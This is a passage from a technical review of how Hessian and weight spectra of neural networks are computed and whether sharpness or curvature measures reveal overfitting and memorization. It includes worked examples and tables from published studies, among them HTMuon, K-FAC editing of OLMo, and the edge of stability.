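The improvement over Muon could still come from the size of the updates. In a matrix with 512 singular values, the fixed sequence makes the Frobenius norm of an update about 29% of Muon's. Tuning the learning rate only partly compensates for this, because weight decay also scales with the learning rate, so smaller updates leave smaller weights. Pang and colleagues found smaller weight norms with HTMuon than with Muon, and they note that small norms often accompany better generalization. Comparing HTMuon with a version of Muon whose weight decay produces equally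 small weights would separate the effect of the heavy tail from that of the smaller weight norm.

Heavier tails also stop helping beyond some point. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for different powers p. A larger p means a heavier tail, and p = 1 gives ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

| p | 0 (Muon) | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.95% | 77.65% | 78.24% | 78.58% | 78.32% | 77.82% |

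The run with the heaviest tail has nearly the lowest accuracy, and a run with a slightly heavier tail than Muon's is less accurate than Muon. The differences are small enough that some of the pattern may be noise, but the results don't support a simple rule that heavier tails are better.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks*, added four kinds of penalty to the loss. One is on the sum of α log λ_max over layers, and another is on the stable rank. The other two are derived from heavy-tailed priors, a power law for the large eigenvalues and a Fréchet distribution for the largest one. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

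| Penalty | Small fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.97% | 92.65% |
| Ordinary weight decay | 55.56% | 93.15% |
| α log λ_max | 55.72% | 93.04% |
| Stable rank | 55.82% | 93.19% |
| Power law | 55.44% | 92.85% |
| Fréchet | 55.45% | 93.07% |

Every heavy-tailed penalty did better than no penalty, but so did ordinary weight decay. In the ResNet, only the stable-rank penalty beat weight decay, by 0.04 points, which is less than the standard error of either result. The power-law penalty did worse than weight decay in both networks.

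Another problem with the α log λ_max penalty is that a network can reduce it by making its tails lighter. Take the eigenvalues 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8, with the tail starting at 1. Their α is 2.12, and with natural logarithms the penalty is 4.41. If the largest eigenvalue shrinks from 8 to 4, α rises to 2.33, which indicates a lighter tail, but the penalty drops to 3.23. The stable rank rises from 1.96 to 2.93, so a penalty on it would discourage this change. An improvement under the α log λ_max penalty could therefore come from smaller weights, as it does with weight decay, rather than from heavier tails.

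## The Hessian spectrum: how it is computed and what it looks like

The Hessian describes how the loss responds to very small changes in a model's weights, whereas deleting singular values tests the response to large ones. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has 7 billion rows and columns, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. At four bytes each, these would fill almost 200 million terabytes, so nobody stores the matrix. Researchers instead compute its products with chosen vectors, and each product has only one entry per weight.

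### Curvature without the matrix

The gradient lists the first derivatives of the loss. If we move the weights slightly in a direction v, the gradient changes at a rate equal to the Hessian–vector product Hv. The earlier model that predicts 2w₁ + w₂ has the gradient (2r, r), where r is the prediction error. Raising w₁ by 0.01 raises r by 0.02 and changes the gradient by (0.04, 0.02). Dividing by 0.01 gives (4, 2), the first column of H. Training software can also compute Hv exactly by automatic differentiation, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary gradient calculations.

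Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative, by repeatedly multiplying a vector by H. Here (1, 0) becomes (4, 2) and then (20, 10), which is five times (4, 2), so the largest eigenvalue is 5. Two steps are enough because the other eigenvalue is 0. If the two largest eigenvalues were 10 and 9, each step would shrink the component along the second eigenvector by only a tenth relative to the component along the first.

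Hutchinson's method estimates the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, by averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1. In the example, (1, 1) gives 9 and (1, −1) gives 1. Their average is 5, the trace, because the off-diagonal entries cancel. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) extends the formula to the sum of any function f of the eigenvalues, which equals the average of vᵀf(H)v. If f is 1 inside a histogram bin and 0 outside, this sum counts the eigenvalues in the bin. The remaining step is to estimate vᵀf(H)v from a manageable number of products.

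### The Lanczos procedure

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature does this by replacing H with a small matrix T:

1. Draw a random vector of length one, q₁.
2. Compute Hq₁, and record α₁ = q₁ᵀHq₁, the curvature along q₁.
3. Subtract from Hq₁ its component along q₁. Record the length of the remainder as β₁, and rescale the remainder to length one to get q₂.
4. Repeat with q₂, q₃ and so on for m steps, each time subtracting the components along the current and previous vectors.
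5. Put the α values on the diagonal of an m-by-m matrix T and the β values on either side of it.
6. Compute the eigenvalues of T, called Ritz values. Give each one a weight equal to the squared first entry of its eigenvector.
7. If needed, average over several random starting vectors, and smooth the resulting points into a curve.

A random vector overlaps about equally with every eigenvector of H, so the weights estimate the share of eigenvalues near each Ritz value.

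Suppose H has eigenvalues 10, 1, 0 and −1, and q₁ overlaps equally with the four eigenvectors. Then α₁ = 2.5, β₁ = 4.39 and α₂ = 7.18. The 2-by-2 matrix T has eigenvalues 9.81 and −0.13, with weights 0.26 and 0.74. After two Hessian-vector products, the larger eigenvalue of T is within 2% of the outlier, and the smaller one represents the other three eigenvalues of H as a single point near their average.

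Finer detail requires more steps. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. Ten steps reach about 1% of the largest eigenvalue, and 1,200 steps reach less than a millionth of it.

Rounding errors gradually make the q vectors less perpendicular, which produces false copies of eigenvalues known as ghosts. Subtracting from each new vector its components along all the earlier ones prevents this, but requires storing them all. For a model with 168 million parameters, Meterez and colleagues stored 1,200 vectors, which took about 750 gigabytes spread over 16 GPUs. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, kept only three vectors at a time to fit the calculation on one GPU. Ghosts appeared, but the estimated curves still matched the known spectra of test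 matrices.

### A bulk near zero and a few outliers

Sagun and colleagues found a bulk and outliers in the Hessian spectra of small networks, and in 2017 they added that the number of outliers often equals the number of classes. Papyan found the same structure in VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters, on several standard datasets. At about the same time, Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the full spectrum through training. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) reports that Ghorbani's group examined how the bulk and outliers respond to architectural choices and to drops in the learning rate.

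Papyan's VGG11 spectra sometimes included negative eigenvalues, even after hundreds of epochs with a carefully chosen learning rate. The loss curves downward along the corresponding eigenvectors, so training had not ended at a minimum in these cases. Counting negative eigenvalues requires a cutoff, because estimates close to zero can have the wrong sign. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) sets the cutoff at a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue.

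The spectra for training and test images also differed clearly in size. An examiner who uses new data because the training data are unavailable therefore measures a different Hessian from the one the developer would measure.

### The Gauss–Newton term and the residual term

Take a model with a single output f and the loss ½(f − y)². Differentiating twice gives

$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j}+(f-y)\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}.$$

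The Hessian is the sum of two terms. The Gauss–Newton term, G, never has negative eigenvalues. The residual term, R, depends on the model's errors and on the curvature of its output with respect to the weights.

Suppose f = w₁w₂, with w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1 and a correct answer of 1. The output is 2, so the error is 1, and

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\3&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

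G has eigenvalues 5 and 0, while H has 5.85 and −0.85. The large eigenvalue comes mainly from G and the negative one from R. If the correct answer were 2, the error would be zero and H would equal G.

For a classifier that turns C scores into probabilities p, the same calculation gives

$$H=\mathrm{Ave}\left[J^{\top}\left(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\right)J\right]+\mathrm{Ave}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{C}(p_k-y_k)\,\nabla^2 f_k\right],$$

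where J contains the derivatives of the scores and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Each example adds at most C directions to G. With 50,000 images and ten classes, G has at most 500,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so in a network with 28 million parameters at least 98% of its eigenvalues are exactly zero. Much of the pile at zero thus reflects the size of the network relative to the dataset.

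Papyan computed the spectra of G and R separately for a VGG11 trained on handwritten digits. The Hessian's outliers appeared at nearly the same positions in G and were absent from R. Most of the bulk came from R on the training data, but its upper tail came from G on the test data.

Granziol (2020), in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*, found outliers in R for a VGG-16 trained on 100 classes, but they were smaller than those in G. The largest outliers can therefore still be attributed to G, though R sometimes has outliers too.

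R also remains after a classifier gets every training example right, because the errors in the formula are p − y, which reach zero only if the network assigns probability 1 to the correct class. Granziol trained a VGG-16 to 100% training accuracy and a loss of about 0.001, and its Hessian still had an eigenvalue of −0.004 or lower. In Papyan's experiments, G grew early in training and later shrank, sometimes until it was negligible compared with R. Growing confidence explains part of G's decline, since p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

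### Why C classes give about C outliers

G is a weighted average of outer products ggᵀ, where each g is the gradient an example would produce if it had a particular label. These gradients cluster by class.

A simplified case shows why clustering matters. Suppose there are ten equally common classes whose average gradients are perpendicular and have length 1. Each example's gradient also has an individual part of length 3, which points in a random direction in a 10,000-dimensional space. The individual parts account for 90% of the total squared length. But each class average contributes an eigenvalue of 1/10 = 0.1, while the individual parts contribute about 9/10,000 = 0.0009 in each direction. The spectrum therefore has ten outliers, each more than 100 times as large as the eigenvalues in the bulk.

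Papyan tested this explanation by subtracting the class-average part from G, and the outliers vanished. The 2020 paper describes a finer pattern: one very large outlier from the average over all classes, C − 1 smaller outliers from differences between classes, and a "mini-bulk" of about C(C − 1) eigenvalues. The mini-bulk comes from pairing an example's actual class with each label it might have had. For ten classes, the three groups contain 1, 9 and about 90 eigenvalues.

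The count isn't exact in practice. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) predicts nine outliers for a ten-class network but reports eight clear ones, with eigenvalues from 20.5 to 828.6. It also predicts that the overall average produces the smallest outlier, whereas Papyan attributes the largest to that average. The smaller eigenvalues were too noisy to settle the matter because the products were computed on only 128 examples at a time.

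The sizes of the outliers also depend on the class balance. In the simplified case, a class with half the examples would contribute an eigenvalue of 0.5 instead of 0.1. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) derives a direct link between the largest eigenvalue and the largest class's share of the data, for linear networks with squared-error loss. Anyone comparing two models on samples with different class balances could therefore mistake a difference in the samples for one in the models.

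Symmetry may also explain the clusters. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: The Origin of Symmetry and Its Breaking*, treats a trained network as a slightly altered version of a highly symmetric one, whose Hessian has many identical eigenvalues. The alteration splits these eigenvalues into the observed clusters. This could explain clusters even where there are no classes, but Papyan's account has been tested directly, and removing the class averages does remove the outliers.

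### Random matrix models of the bulk

Some theories of the loss assume that G follows the Marchenko–Pastur (MP) law and R the semicircle law. Granziol compared both assumptions with a VGG-16 that had about 15.3 million parameters and 100 classes. If we treat its 50,000 training images as 5 million independent gradient vectors, the MP law puts about two-thirds of G's eigenvalues at zero and the rest between 0.56σ² and 7.6σ², leaving a gap between zero and 0.56σ². The measured spectrum had no such gap. Most of its eigenvalues lay close to zero, and their density fell rapidly away from zero. R also had a sharp peak at zero, where a semicircle is broad and smooth.

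Products of random matrices fit better, which makes sense because a network's derivatives multiply contributions from successive layers. The product of five independent standard normal numbers has a root-mean-square size of 1 but a geometric-mean size of only 0.04. Most such products are tiny and a few are large, much like the eigenvalues in the bulk. Granziol also got better fits from random matrices with most entries set to zero. In the real Hessian, 84% of the sampled entries were below one millionth, though only 8% were small enough to count as zero.

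Random matrix theory predicts the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues, even though its semicircle law doesn't fit the shape of the whole histogram. Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, computed exact Hessians for networks with up to about 20,000 parameters. The ratios of adjacent gaps closely matched those of random symmetric matrices in image classifiers and in a network that predicted bicycle rentals. They first had to remove eigenvalues indistinguishable from zero, which made up 29% to 40% of the spectrum in one network.

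These results are compatible because a smooth distortion of the eigenvalues can change their histogram completely while barely changing the ratios of neighbouring gaps, which reflect the repulsion between eigenvalues rather than their overall density. Suppose a random symmetric matrix has neighbouring eigenvalues of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.03, so the second gap is twice the first. Cubing every eigenvalue turns the semicircular histogram into one with a sharp peak at zero. The three eigenvalues become 8.000, 8.121 and 8.365, and the second gap is now 2.03 times the first.

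As Loftus found with weight matrices, Baskerville and colleagues saw no discernible difference between trained and untrained networks in the gaps between Hessian eigenvalues, so these gaps are of little use for judging a model's quality.

### How batch size moves the outliers

A Hessian computed from a small batch of examples equals the true Hessian plus sampling noise. If the noise has a semicircle spectrum with radius ρ for one example and shrinks as one over the square root of the batch size b, a true outlier at θ appears at

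$$\theta+\frac{\rho^2}{4b\theta}.$$

With θ = 10 and ρ = 40, the outlier appears at 10.6 for a batch of 64 and at 12.5 for a batch of 16. For a batch of 4, it reaches the edge of the noise at 20 and is no longer distinguishable from the noise. Small batches therefore exaggerate the largest curvatures and can hide the smaller outliers.

In *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022) derive a more general formula that doesn't require a semicircle. It assumes that the noise's eigenvectors point in effectively random directions, which can hold for many different histograms. They tested the formula on the five largest outliers of three networks. Before training, it fitted all three well. For a ResNet, the fit worsened early in training but was good again by the end. For a VGG-16, it failed almost completely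 by the end, and for a small fully connected network it was poor after one epoch. The noise also usually didn't shrink at the expected square-root rate. These results provide weaker support than the gap measurements, so correcting small-batch eigenvalues with the formula is risky, and repeating the calculation with larger batches is safer.

### Language models with billions of parameters

Large language models are split across many GPUs, and gathering all their weights for each product would be slow. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, avoid this by computing two ordinary gradients, one on each side of the current weights:

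$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

Each GPU shifts only its own share of the weights. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, one Hessian-vector product took about 22 seconds on eight GPUs, compared with 90 seconds for an earlier tool.

If the step size ε is too large, the estimate includes changes in curvature along the step, and if it is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal and rounding errors dominate their difference. Granziol and Juarev calculate that the best ε is roughly 0.001 to 0.01 for 32-bit numbers, with an error near 10⁻⁵. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, it is about 0.1, with an error near 0.01.

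In a test on Pythia with 160 million parameters, clear outliers appeared only for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001, mostly below the calculated range. At 0.00001 and at 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. A badly chosen ε can make a trained model look unstructured, so the calculation is worth repeating with several values. Using 30 times as many examples barely changed the spectrum.

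The largest model whose spectrum Granziol and Juarev computed is OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, evaluated on Wikipedia text in sequences of 64 tokens. The spectrum contains very large negative eigenvalues. They infer that the model hasn't memorized this text and suggest a possible link to hallucination, but they call the plot only indicative. The inference is weak, because a VGG-16 network in Granziol's earlier work also had a negative eigenvalue after it had fitted every training label. The calculation used ten Lanczos steps and didn't correct the loss of perpendicularity among the Lanczos vectors. Ten steps can reveal the extremes of a spectrum but little about the shape of its bulk.

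Meterez and colleagues measured the spectrum of a smaller model in much more detail. They trained a transformer to predict the next token from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, so each token acts as a class. With batch sizes of 1 and 64, the spectrum had a separate group of about 8,192 large eigenvalues, mostly associated with the layer that produces the token scores. The link between classes and outliers therefore extends to language models. At a batch size of 1,024, the group was no longer distinct, which they attribute to the way the Adam optimizer rescales each weight's updates.

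Beyond this group, the i-th largest eigenvalue fell roughly as i^(−0.96) for G and i^(−0.65) for the Hessian, which correspond to density exponents α of about 2.0 and 2.5. The tail had nearly the same shape at every batch size, especially for G, so it is a poor indicator of batch size. WeightWatcher's guidelines for α are meant for weight matrices, so they don't apply to these values, which describe the curvature of the loss.

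Many methods simplify the Hessian by setting the interactions between layers to zero, which leaves one block per layer. For the two-weight model, this would keep the 4 and the 1 but replace both 2s with zeros. The approximate eigenvalues would be 4 and 1 instead of 5 and 0, so the flat direction would disappear.

Granziol and Juarev tested this simplification by comparing each layer's part of Hv with the result of using that layer's block alone.

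| Model | Layers | Relative error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 28 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek Coder, 1.3 billion, fine-tuned on code | 24 | 1.21 | 0.004 |

A perfect approximation would have an error of 0 and a similarity of 1. The Qwen result could occur even if no single interaction is stronger than a layer's own block. If each of the 27 other layers contributes independently with about half the strength of that block, together they give an error of about 0.93 and a similarity of about 0.36, close to the measured values.

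The DeepSeek result is harder to interpret, because rounding errors alone could bring the similarity close to zero. The average difference between the two products was 0.004, below the error that Granziol and Juarev expect from bfloat16, and their fine-tuning setup used mixed precision. Computing the same product twice with different step sizes would show how much of the disagreement is numerical. The Qwen result still shows that separate spectra for each layer can't replace the spectrum of the whole model, though a layer-by-layer approximation may work well enough for a narrower purpose such as compression.

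## Whether curvature reveals overfitting and memorization

Researchers have used curvature to look for poor generalization and memorized training examples. The work on generalization began with the idea that networks that generalize well lie in flat parts of the loss surface.

### Flat minima and large batches

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that flat minima generalize better. The loss surface for new data has its minimum in a slightly different place from the one for training data. If the minimum moves a distance d along a direction with curvature λ, the trained weights have an extra loss of ½λd² on the new data. With d = 0.1, the extra loss is 0.01 for λ = 2 and 0.5 for λ = 100. Weights at a flat minimum can also be rounded with little increase in loss, so they need fewer digits, and according to one theory of learning, models with shorter descriptions generalize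 better.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, applied this idea to batch size. They trained six networks with two batch sizes, 256 examples and a tenth of the training set. To measure sharpness, they searched a tiny box around the final weights for the highest loss and recorded its relative increase over the loss at those weights. The table shows four of the six networks.

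| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |

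Large batches gave lower accuracy and much sharper minima in all six networks, but the increase in sharpness poorly predicted the loss of accuracy. Sharpness rose more than 160-fold in the digit network, where accuracy fell by 0.2 points, but only about ninefold in the CIFAR-100 network, where accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

Larger batches meant fewer updates, as in Martin and Mahoney's AlexNet experiment. One remedy is to train for longer, as *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) proposes. According to *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later experiments traced the accuracy gap to the number of updates and closed it by adjusting that number. Batch size can therefore change both sharpness and accuracy without one causing the other.

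### One function, two curvatures

In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection. Take a model with two weights that outputs f = uv, and the loss ½(uv − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give an output of 1 and a loss of zero. At any such minimum, the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}v^2&1\\1&u^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues u² + v² and 0. The largest eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although the two models are the same function. The layer rescaling described earlier gives ReLU networks the same freedom. As *Flatness After All?* (2025) notes, a deep network can therefore generalize well at a minimum of any sharpness.

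In this example, rescaling can raise the curvature without limit but can't lower it below 2, the smallest value of u² + v² when uv = 1. This kind of rescaling alone can therefore explain a high curvature but not a low one.

Kwon and colleagues answered the objection in 2021 with adaptive sharpness, which measures each weight's change relative to the weight's size. For small changes, this amounts to multiplying each Hessian entry H_ij by |w_i||w_j|. In the example, every entry becomes 1 at both points, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 at both.

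The adjustment doesn't remove the effect of a classifier's confidence. For example, a two-class model with one weight w and an input of 1 gives the correct class a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Its adjusted curvature, w²p(1 − p), is 0.20, 0.42, 0.28 and 0.02 for w = 1, 2, 4 and 8, although the model makes the same decision each time. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues therefore also measure sharpness after dividing the class scores by their standard deviation in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) notes a similar weakness in relative flatness, another adjusted measure. A change in relative flatness during grokking doesn't by itself show that flatness made the network generalize.

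### Thousands of image classifiers

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested 40 measures on 2,187 CIFAR-10 networks, covering every combination of three values for seven training and design settings. With repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network at nearly the same loss, so differences in fit couldn't explain much of the generalization gap. The table gives Kendall correlations with that gap. A useful measure should have a positive correlation.

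| Measure | All networks | Only learning rate varies | Only depth varies | Only dropout varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.82 | −0.36 |
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to the weights | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.67 | −0.91 | −0.76 |
| The setting itself | – | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Scaled sharpness was among the best measures. Its correlation of 0.48 means it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. The spectral bound ordered only about 23% correctly. It multiplies the layers' spectral norms, so extra layers tend to raise it, but the deeper networks in this study had smaller generalization gaps.

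The last row ranks networks by the setting that varied, using the usual expectation about its effect (for example, that higher learning rates generalize better). Sharpness barely beat this ranking for learning rate and did far worse for dropout. Jiang and colleagues also calculate that a measure based only on network depth and otherwise random would score 0.36 across all networks. But it would average only 0.11 over the seven single-setting comparisons, compared with 0.52 for scaled sharpness, so sharpness reflects more than depth.

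A measure's average error can hide consistent failures. If a measure is always right in nine settings and always wrong in a tenth, its average error is 10%, but it will mislead anyone comparing models that differ in the tenth setting every time. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) tested 24 measures for such failures, using 1.6 million comparisons of networks that differed in one setting. For at least one change of setting, each measure predicted the wrong direction of the change in generalization with every random seed. Spectral measures also did poorly on average, while some flatness measures did well.

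Success in every setting is a severe test, and a measure that fails it may still be useful within known limits. For example, Dziugaite and colleagues found that most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. But an outside examiner often doesn't know which settings differ between two models.

### Transformers and reversed signs

Andriushchenko and colleagues extended the tests to larger models and used adaptive sharpness, to which Dinh's objection does not apply. They compared sharpness with test error because the two should rise together if flat minima generalize better.

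| Models | Correlation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image–text model, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | No useful ranking on ImageNet; negative on sketches and other unusual images |
| 50 BERT models fine-tuned with different random seeds | At most 0.04 |
| 200 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the scores are normalized |
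| 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | As low as −0.68 without normalization |

The BERT models' error rates on one set of unusual sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, but sharpness did not reflect this difference. Among the ResNets, sharpness tracked error well within groups that used the same data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), but not across groups. Weight metrics had the same problem in the 2020 contest.

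Andriushchenko and colleagues use a larger version of the uv model to show why there may be no single definition of sharpness that works. The model's predictions depend on a list of coefficients, each the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. A model with coefficients (3, 0, 0) has lower average-case sharpness than one with (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), at 3 versus 4.5, but higher worst-case sharpness, at 3 versus 1.5. The sum is the better guide if only a few inputs matter, but an examiner would have to know that only a few do.

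### The edge of stability

The learning rate explains part of these reversals. On the loss ½λx², where λ is the curvature, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, this factor is −0.5 for a curvature of 150, so x shrinks in magnitude, and −1.5 for a curvature of 250, so x grows in magnitude. The boundary is λ = 2/η, which is 200 here.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues described the edge of stability, a regime in which gradient descent on the full dataset keeps the Hessian's largest eigenvalue near 2 divided by the learning rate. Halving the learning rate then doubles the eigenvalue. If the largest eigenvalue is 200 in one network and 100 in another, the difference may only reflect learning rates of 0.01 and 0.02.

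The same limit affects Dinh's example. With η = 0.1, it is 20, so gradient descent can settle stably at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) makes the general point that the ordinary Hessian still governs training, even though rescaling changes it.

Noise from small batches also pushes networks towards flat regions. Di Carlo and colleagues joined pairs of trained image classifiers by paths of low loss, placed networks partway along a path and restricted training to it. The networks drifted back to the flatter ends, sometimes as the loss rose, and moved faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates. This could explain why Keskar's large-batch networks reached sharper minima, whether or not sharpness harmed their accuracy.

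A training setting that lowers sharpness can help some models and hurt others. High learning rates often improve networks trained from scratch, but in fine-tuning they can damage the base model's features. In the CLIP comparison, higher learning rates went with flatter minima and worse results on unusual images.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have found other ways these measures fail. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 classifiers on small images of clothing. Changing the learning rate tenfold reversed how the path norm, a measure built from products of weights along paths through the network, responded to label noise. PAC-Bayes measures calculated from the weights were less sensitive to training settings but typically didn't respond to label noise at all. One of the best known of these gave almost the same values for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs,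 though the test errors differed clearly. In Loftus's experiments, by contrast, α did respond to label noise.

There is less evidence for language models, but it is more favourable. *Flatness After All?* cites a 2023 experiment in which the trace of the Hessian during pre-training correlated strongly with the gap on later tasks. *TuneAhead* (2026) predicts how well fine-tuning will work from a short trial run. One of its inputs, the average rise in loss after adding random noise to the weights, separated datasets on which the model generalized well from those it heavily overfitted. *TuneAhead* avoids estimating the Hessian trace directly because the estimates are unstable and take too much computation for large models.

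The average rise in loss under small noise with standard deviation σ is about ½σ² times the trace, so it has the same scaling problem. With σ = 0.1, the rise is 0.01 at (1, 1) in the uv model and 0.5 at (10, 0.1). The problem should be smaller when short trial runs all start from one base model, because their weights remain on similar scales. This result therefore gives little support for comparing unrelated models. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) says that researchers have barely examined the link between sharpness and generalization for LoRA.

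*Local Properties of Neural Networks Through the Lens of Layer-wise Hessians* (Bolshim and Kugaevskikh, 2025) reports that layer-wise Hessians correlate strongly with generalization in 111 experiments on small networks. However, these are Hessians of the sum of a layer's outputs, not of the loss. With ReLU, each output is either zero or a linear function of the layer's weights, so the Hessian is zero almost everywhere. The method may describe layers with curved activation functions, but it can't diagnose overfitting in a ReLU layer.

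Researchers are still proposing new definitions, including those in *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) and *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026). Given the earlier reversals, a high correlation in one family of models isn't enough to recommend a measure for another family.

### Memorized examples are sharp alone and flat on average

Memorization concerns individual examples, so researchers have also computed curvature one example at a time. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which memorized examples had unusually high curvature. If the model fits an example only through a precise combination of weights, a small change to those weights sharply raises the loss on that example. Some of these studies measure curvature with respect to the input, such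 as the pixels of an image, instead of the weights.

Averaging over many examples reverses the pattern. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, each with a curvature of 1 in a shared direction. One memorized example also has a curvature of 100 in a private direction. In the average Hessian, the shared direction still has a curvature of 1, but the private one has only 100/1,000 = 0.1. The memorized example's sharpest direction is therefore among the flat ones for the whole dataset.

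Merullo and colleagues used this reversal to remove memorized text from OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters. They approximated the curvature of each weight matrix with a method called K-FAC:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each matrix, record the inputs and the gradients at its outputs.
2. Find the main directions of variation among the inputs, with strengths μ_j, and among the gradients, with strengths λ_i.
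3. Split the weight matrix into components, one for each pair of directions, and assign each component a curvature of λ_iμ_j.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and delete the rest.

With gradient strengths of 4 and 1 and input strengths of 3 and 1, the curvatures are 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first is 60% of the total, so the edit would keep only that component.

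The table shows how often the model reproduced memorized passages exactly. BalancedSubnet is a competing method that uses a list of memorized passages to learn which weights to remove. That list did not include the quotations.

| Edit | Passages from training text | Historical quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
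| Removing small singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The third row matters most to an examiner without data, because removing small singular values requires only the weights and worked almost as well as K-FAC. However, the 1-billion-parameter model still reproduced 39.6% of the quotations after this edit, compared with 27.7% after K-FAC. For both methods, Merullo and colleagues also needed known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

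The edit also damaged other abilities. The K-FAC model kept 66–74% of its original scores on mathematics. In one word problem, it set up every step correctly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It kept 74–86% of its scores on questions that required recalling facts, and its accuracy on less common facts, such as the names of companies' chief executives, fell by as much as 78%. It kept 95–106% of its scores on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions whose answers were in the supplied text.

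These losses limit the method as a memorization detector. In one layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to ordinary text, but arithmetic also depended heavily on flat directions. Treating this response as proof of memorization would therefore wrongly flag some ordinary calculations. The method also requires candidate passages, because the curvatures alone don't identify which text a model has memorized.

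K-FAC treats each matrix separately, a simplification that Granziol and Juarev found inaccurate for whole language models. This makes it less certain that the deleted directions are flat in the true Hessian, but it doesn't undermine the measured drop in recitation.

Image generators show the same difference between single examples and averages. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares curvature on training images with curvature on held-out images during training. The model's shift to memorizing is marked by the point where the two curvatures separate, but the curvature at an individual image doesn't show how many copies of it were in the training data. This comparison requires both sets of images and checkpoints from training, which few outside examiners have.

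### How the choice of data and loss changes the answer

An examiner with labelled test data can measure accuracy directly, and the comparisons above give little reason to use sharpness instead. Curvature is more useful for investigating what accuracy doesn't measure, such as how much the loss would rise if a developer rounded the weights, or whether the model's output on a passage it may have memorized depends on different weights from its output on similar passages outside the training data.

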